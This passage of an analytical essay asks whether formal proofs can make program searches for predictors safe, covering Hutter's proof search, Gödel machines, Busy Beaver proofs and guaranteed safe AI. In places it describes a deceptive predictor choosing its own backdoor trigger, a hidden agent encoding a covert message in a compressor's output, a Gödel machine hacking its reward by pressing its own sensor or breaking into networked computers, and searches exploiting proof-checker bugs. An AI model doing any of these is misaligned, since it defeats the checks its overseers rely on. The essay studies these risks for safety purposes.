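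2. A random draw picks one input, called the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the function with another from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can use the function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on a given input, and become suspicious if the actual answer differs from the prediction. How well this works depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times the share of inputs the attacker may change. If the dimension is 100 and the share is one in a million, the chance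 is on the order of one in 10,000.

For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes only about as long as running one tree. For general circuits, Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists. Their proof relies on obfuscation, which Christiano had identified as a difficulty in 2018.

A narrow class can thus make rare bad behaviour detectable, even if it doesn't prevent it. But the result assumes a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, detection could fail even in very simple classes. A deceptive predictor would have strong reason to choose its own trigger, and it might change its predictions on many inputs after deployment.

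Ordinary text is the hardest case because nobody knows equations for what people will write. Modest differences in compression also come with large differences in ability. Among OpenAI's models, those that could converse fluently and those that could solve open problems in mathematics differed in compression by less than a quarter. A class of programs that compresses text only somewhat worse than the best networks may therefore lack most of the abilities people want from those networks.

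## What a theorem prover can and cannot rule out

Restricting the search to a narrow class of programs excludes useful predictors along with dangerous ones. The commenter who answered Yudkowsky in 2008 wanted to keep every compressor in the search and use a theorem prover to pick out the efficient ones. With this kind of proof filter, the search analyzes each candidate's code and may run or adopt the candidate only after finding a formal proof that it has some stated property.

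A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding such a list can be very hard, but checking it is routine. A small program can do it, so readers don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

No candidate runs before it has a proof, so the filter protects the stage at which Yudkowsky's break-in would happen. It may protect much less once someone uses the winning program, because the proof covers only the property that people chose to prove.

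### Hutter's search through proofs

Six years before the exchange, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a search of this kind. It starts from a program p* that computes some function correctly but perhaps slowly, and looks for faster programs that compute the same function. The main idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is to go through all proofs instead of all programs. Three procedures run side by side:

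1. Procedure A gets 10% of the computing time. It lists proofs in order of length and looks for any that end with a statement of this form: "Program p gives the same output as p* on every input, and its running time never exceeds t." It adds each such pair of p and t to a list.
2. Procedure B also gets 10%. It works out the time limits on the list for the actual input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
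3. Procedure C gets the other 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B has found a better program. It stops when a program finishes.

Let p be any program that has such a proof, and let T(x) be the time needed to compute its limit t(x). Hutter proved that the whole search then takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × T(x) + c

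steps, where d and c depend on p but not on the input. Time limits are usually quick to compute, so on large enough inputs the search is only about five times slower than the limit for the best program that anyone could prove correct and fast. For example, we could give it the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps. It would eventually find Strassen's method, whose steps grow only as n to the power 2.81, without anyone telling it that the method exists.

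The constants spoil this in practice. Hutter's estimates are

d = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t)

c = 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × (length of the proof)²

apart from a further constant factor in c. If p takes 1,000 bits, t takes 100 and the proof takes 10,000, d is about 5 × 10³³² and c is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰. Both are far beyond even the computer with the mass of the galaxy. With 10³⁰ steps, the search would reach proofs of about 80 bits, or ten characters. Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would bring the constants down.

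Because p has to give the same output as p* on every input, an agent hidden inside p couldn't change the output. But p also reproduces any faults in p*. If p* is a predictor and simulated beings influence its forecasts, the faster program will make the same forecasts. Hutter's search can speed up a predictor that someone has already specified, but it can't find one that predicts better.

Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that no proof in the search's formal system can show that the search computes the same function as p*. Such a proof would also show that the system is free of contradictions, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The search would therefore fail its own filter, although people can see from outside the system why it works.

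### An agent built with a proof filter

Hutter had earlier used proofs in AIXItl, a version of the ideal agent AIXI limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. AIXItl first searches for programs with a proof that they never overestimate the reward their own behaviour would bring. At each decision it runs all of them. Each program outputs an action and a reward estimate, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could have its action chosen every time by outputting an enormous estimate.

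Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time t and program length l. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, or about 10³⁶ for 100-bit programs that run for a million steps. AIXItl is impractical, but its proof filter clearly doesn't keep agents out, since the filter's purpose is to choose an agent's actions.

### Which property the proof covers

For a compressor, an obvious property to prove is that decoding restores every file within some time limit. Proofs of correct restoration, without the time limit, already exist for real software. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write and check formal proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. The main theorem, which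 kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces, is that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte gives back the original.

A hidden agent in a compressor with this guarantee and a time limit couldn't alter the restored file. It could still make the compressed file longer than necessary, choose when to finish within the limit, and cause side effects if the language allows them. It could also hide a message in its choice between equally good encodings. If there are two ways to encode the data at each of 1,000 places, the compressed file can carry a hidden message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. A specification that fixes the exact encoding of every file, as Hutter's does, would prevent this.

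The theorem doesn't require any compression, though. A program that returns every file unchanged also satisfies it. We can't prove that a program shortens every file, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so at least two files would have to share an encoding. We can prove more modest claims, such as that a program's output is never more than 2 bits longer than context tree weighting's. But a person has to choose the method for comparison, and the proof gives no reason to expect the program to predict better than that method.

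A theorem prover cannot prove from the axioms of mathematics that a program will predict tomorrow's data well, because those axioms don't describe the world. Whatever an office thermometer has recorded so far, the next reading could logically be higher or lower. A prover can establish conditional statements, such as that the program's errors will stay below a certain level if each reading depends only on the last five. Whether the readings meet that condition depends on the office's heating. Hutter acknowledges that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

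The growth rates by which the commenter wanted to judge compressors are a poor guide to their speed on any particular file. A program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n steps on n bytes is faster than one that takes n² steps only on files of more than 10¹⁰⁰ bytes. Hutter ended his paper by wondering whether a search for the lowest growth rates usually leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size, and his examples suggested that it does.

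To rank candidates by how well they compress one real file, the search must find the length of each encoding. A proof can establish that length, but usually the only available proof follows the computation step by step, which means the prover runs the candidate. It does this inside an evaluator, which gives the same good protection as a sealed interpreter.

Step-by-step evaluation of this kind is also slow. Lean can instead compile a calculation to native code and accept the answer, but people then have to trust the compiler as well as the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a rare case in which the compiled code and the logical definition of a function gave different answers. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch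 within five days.

The commenter was therefore right about the search in the reply, but Yudkowsky's search is different. A search that accepts compressors only for their proved growth rates can't identify an unusually good predictor. Legg's earlier result about the limits of proof suggests that it couldn't certify very powerful predictors either. A program containing an agent could still have the proved property, but the search wouldn't favour it. The search would have to score candidates on data to find a predictor like Yudkowsky's, and the safety of running them would then depend on their isolation.

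### What Rice's and Chaitin's theorems imply

Two results seem to threaten the idea of a proof filter. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a decoder ever returns a wrong file. We could take any program P and write a decoder that first runs P and then returns a wrong file. It does so only if P halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

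A filter can guarantee that every program it accepts has a given property, because it may reject any program it can't settle. If it finds no proof for our strange decoder within an hour, it rejects the decoder, and it will reject some harmless programs too. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, because it only concerns checkers that must answer correctly about every program. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion of RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту*, a news article about the mathematical limits of AI, that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour.

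Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved about whether a file can be compressed further. For any consistent formal system, there is a length L such that the system can't prove, for any particular file, that every program that prints it is longer than L bits. Suppose a system could prove that some file needs a program of more than 20,000 bits. We could write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one like this, then prints the file. If that program took 10,000 bits, including the axioms, it would print a file that had been proved to need more than 20,000, which is a contradiction.

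On these figures, nobody using that system could prove that no 2,500-byte program prints the Hutter Prize file, although such a program almost certainly doesn't exist. Proving that a given length is enough is easy once someone has a program of that length that prints the file. A safety filter never has to prove that a program is the shortest, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't limit it.

### A proof filter that permits self-improvement

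The commenter expected proof to keep out a self-improving AI. A year after Hutter's paper, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that uses proof to improve itself. It starts with a program for dealing with its surroundings, however crudely, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about the environment. It then works as follows:

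1. The proof searcher generates a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof.
2. It checks whether the proof ends with the target theorem, which states that making this rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. If so, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. It therefore accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that continuing to search wouldn't be worth more. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites globally optimal, but they are optimal only relative to the axioms and the definition of reward.

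One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A robot's designers might intend those bits to report that it has finished a task. If the axioms imply that the robot can set the bits more often by pressing the sensor itself, a rewrite that makes it do so brings more reward and meets the proof requirement. Likewise, if we rewarded a Gödel machine for every bit it saved in compressing a live stream of data, and its axioms described other computers on the network, it might be able to prove that breaking into those computers and using them would increase its reward, and the break-in would then count as a self-improvement with a valid proof.

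In practice, proofs of this kind are a severe restriction. A Gödel machine can make only improvements whose value it can prove, and its designers would need accurate axioms for everything that affects the reward. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by the theoretical limits, arguing that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often make improvements without proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved by testing their changes instead.

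### A program search settled by proof

Mathematicians have used formal proofs to complete one large search over programs, which comes from the Busy Beaver problem that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The problem concerns all Turing machines with n internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with zeros. Some of these machines run forever. The problem is to find the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

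*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) used the proof assistant Coq to prove that a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine started on a blank tape runs for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. Such a machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule has 21 options, including being left blank, which makes 21¹⁰ or about 16.7 trillion machines. Specifying one of them takes 44 bits, so brute force could in principle run them all, but running a machine for longer cannot by itself show that it never stops.

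The proof first reduces the number of machines. It starts with a machine that has no rules and runs it until it reaches a step with no rule. It then makes a copy for each rule that could fill the gap and repeats the process on each copy. Machines don't need separate treatment if they differ only in rules they never use or in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

For most of the machines that never stop, the proof uses a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which no situation makes the machine stop. For example, a machine that moves right forever, writing ones, is always in the same state with only zeros ahead of it. If no rule can change that, it will never stop. The collaborators wrote general procedures for finding such sets and proved the procedures correct, so they didn't have to write a separate proof for each of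 millions of machines.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for any computer to simulate one at a time. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq checks the complete proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only 121 lines to see what the proof establishes.

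The proof runs many of the machines inside Coq, including the longest-running one that stops. This is safe because a Turing machine can only change its own tape. The oddities that Blanchard and colleagues found include machines that count in unusual ways, such as one based on the Fibonacci numbers. A thorough examination of 44-bit programs therefore found strange algorithms that nobody had designed, but they were counters rather than agents.

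Six-state machines are far harder to solve, although each takes only about 56 bits to describe. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 1,303 machines remained unsolved on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. The number of steps in the longest known run that stops is a tower of powers of ten (10^10^10 and so on) whose height is itself too large to write out.

Whether Antihydra, one of the unsolved machines, ever stops depends on a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of that at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. The problem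 resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about a similar sequence.

AI systems have recently made much of the progress. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to find exact arithmetic rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, and to prove in Lean that the machines follow them. The rules turn the question of whether each machine stops into a question about numbers, like the one for Antihydra, but they don't answer it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number of unsolved machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 to 797 in September, and that AI solvers were responsible for much of the drop.

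The usual axioms of mathematics can't settle whether some larger machines ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches through all the proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem the theory can't prove that it does. A filter that relied on the same theory and accepted only machines proven never to stop would therefore reject this one.

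A Busy Beaver researcher has to settle every machine, but a proof filter can reject the programs it can't settle and still accept the others. The tree of six-state machines contains about 33 billion machines, so rejecting the 1,303 unsolved ones would exclude about one in 25 million. A filter would probably reject a much larger share of useful predictors, which are far longer and need to satisfy more complicated properties.

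### Proving that a program stays confined

It would be hard to prove that a program contains no agent, because nobody has a formal definition that reliably separates agents from other programs. Confinement is much easier to define. A confined candidate reads only its input and its own memory, and changes only its memory and its output. To prove that a candidate is confined, we look for a set of situations that the program can't leave and that contains no forbidden action. The same method is used to prove that a Turing machine never stops.

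In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. One of their examples was a program that selects network messages inside an operating system, where a stray write to memory could do great damage. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't have to trust the program's author, which in a program search could even be a dangerous AI.

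For example, a proof of confinement for the faulty interpreter with 65,536 memory cells would have to show that every cell number the candidate uses lies between 0 and 65,535. The proof is simple if the candidate always divides the number by 65,536 and uses the remainder. If the candidate calculates the number in a complicated way, the proof may be very long, and adding a check to the candidate would be easier.

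It is more efficient to correct the interpreter and prove once that no program it runs can write outside those cells than to prove this separately for each candidate. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because every program run in this interpreter has the property. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. Later proofs covered the separation between programs running on it. But the proofs assume the hardware works correctly, and they don't rule out programs passing messages through the timing of operations.

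The Lean version of zlib shows both the strength and the limits of such proofs. In a test described on kirancodes.me, an AI agent attacked it with more than 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the proved code. The agent did find a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

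The proof checker can have flaws too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. An independent checker lacked this flaw but had another, and a single proof could exploit both. Using several checkers still helps because, according to a presentation from Lean, disagreements between them can reveal mistakes that no single checker would catch.

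If a search rewards candidates for passing the filter, exploiting a bug in the checker earns the same reward as a genuine proof. A blind search is unlikely to find such an exploit, but a language model might well find one. Trail of Bits discovered the mismatch in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from a program's memory to its effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

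They mainly argue that testing isn't enough. A system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, and conditions may change after the test ends. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone could write an adequate world model for a general AI. To prove that publishing a forecast of a bank's failure won't start a run on the bank, for example, we would need axioms about how depositors react to forecasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model should err on the side of caution where it can, for example by allowing for a wide range of reactions. But if the model allows for depositors who might panic at any forecast, we can't prove any forecast safe. If it leaves out real reactions, a forecast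 may start a run despite a valid proof that it won't.

As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, harm and causation are also hard to formalise, and specifications often differ substantially from what people intended. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them. If the specifications are learned, the guarantee depends on how well they were learned.

The bridge comparison supports the programme where people understand the relevant physics. It helps less with predictions about people, because there is no comparable theory of human behaviour. For a compression search, the approach is most useful when the world model covers only the computer and the specification requires only confinement.

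### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the labor required was a strong objection to this. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find such proofs slow and error-prone to write, and reports that an AI coding agent could complete surprisingly many complex steps.

Computer-checked proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that in July 2026 a contributor used Claude to translate the five-state Busy Beaver proof into Lean, except for two machines whose proofs followed within days.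 In November, BusyBeaverWiki reported that a contributor had used Rocq, the new name for Coq, to confirm AI-written Lean proofs for 22 machines with two states and five symbols.

A search could therefore require proofs that nobody would have paid for in 2008. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens of model output, so requiring a separate proof on that scale for each of a million candidates would still take a great deal of computation. It is much more efficient to prove an interpreter or a general checking procedure correct once, as the Busy Beaver researchers did.

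Deciding what to prove is no easier when proofs take less work. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a separate tool confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's standard mathematical library. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a predictor to be harmless. Even the specification for a file compressor left out the archive reader. An AI can suggest specifications too, but people still have to judge whether a specification matches what they want, because a proof can't establish that.

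The prover in Hutter's algorithm, Procedure A, only lists proofs, so it is no more an agent than GZIP is, but it would never reach the proof of Fermat's theorem. The model that wrote that proof was a general-purpose model produced by a search over network weights, and it worked as a team of agents with tools. In practice, then, the commenter's safeguard depends on the kind of system that people in the 2008 discussion worried about.

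An independent checker removes the need to trust such a prover's proofs, but it doesn't restrict what the prover does while it works. The prover's developers therefore need to isolate it like any other agent and let out only the candidate program and its proof. The prover also chooses which of the many programs that satisfy the specification to submit. If the specification requires only that decoding restores every file, the prover could choose a compressor that hides 125 characters in its output.
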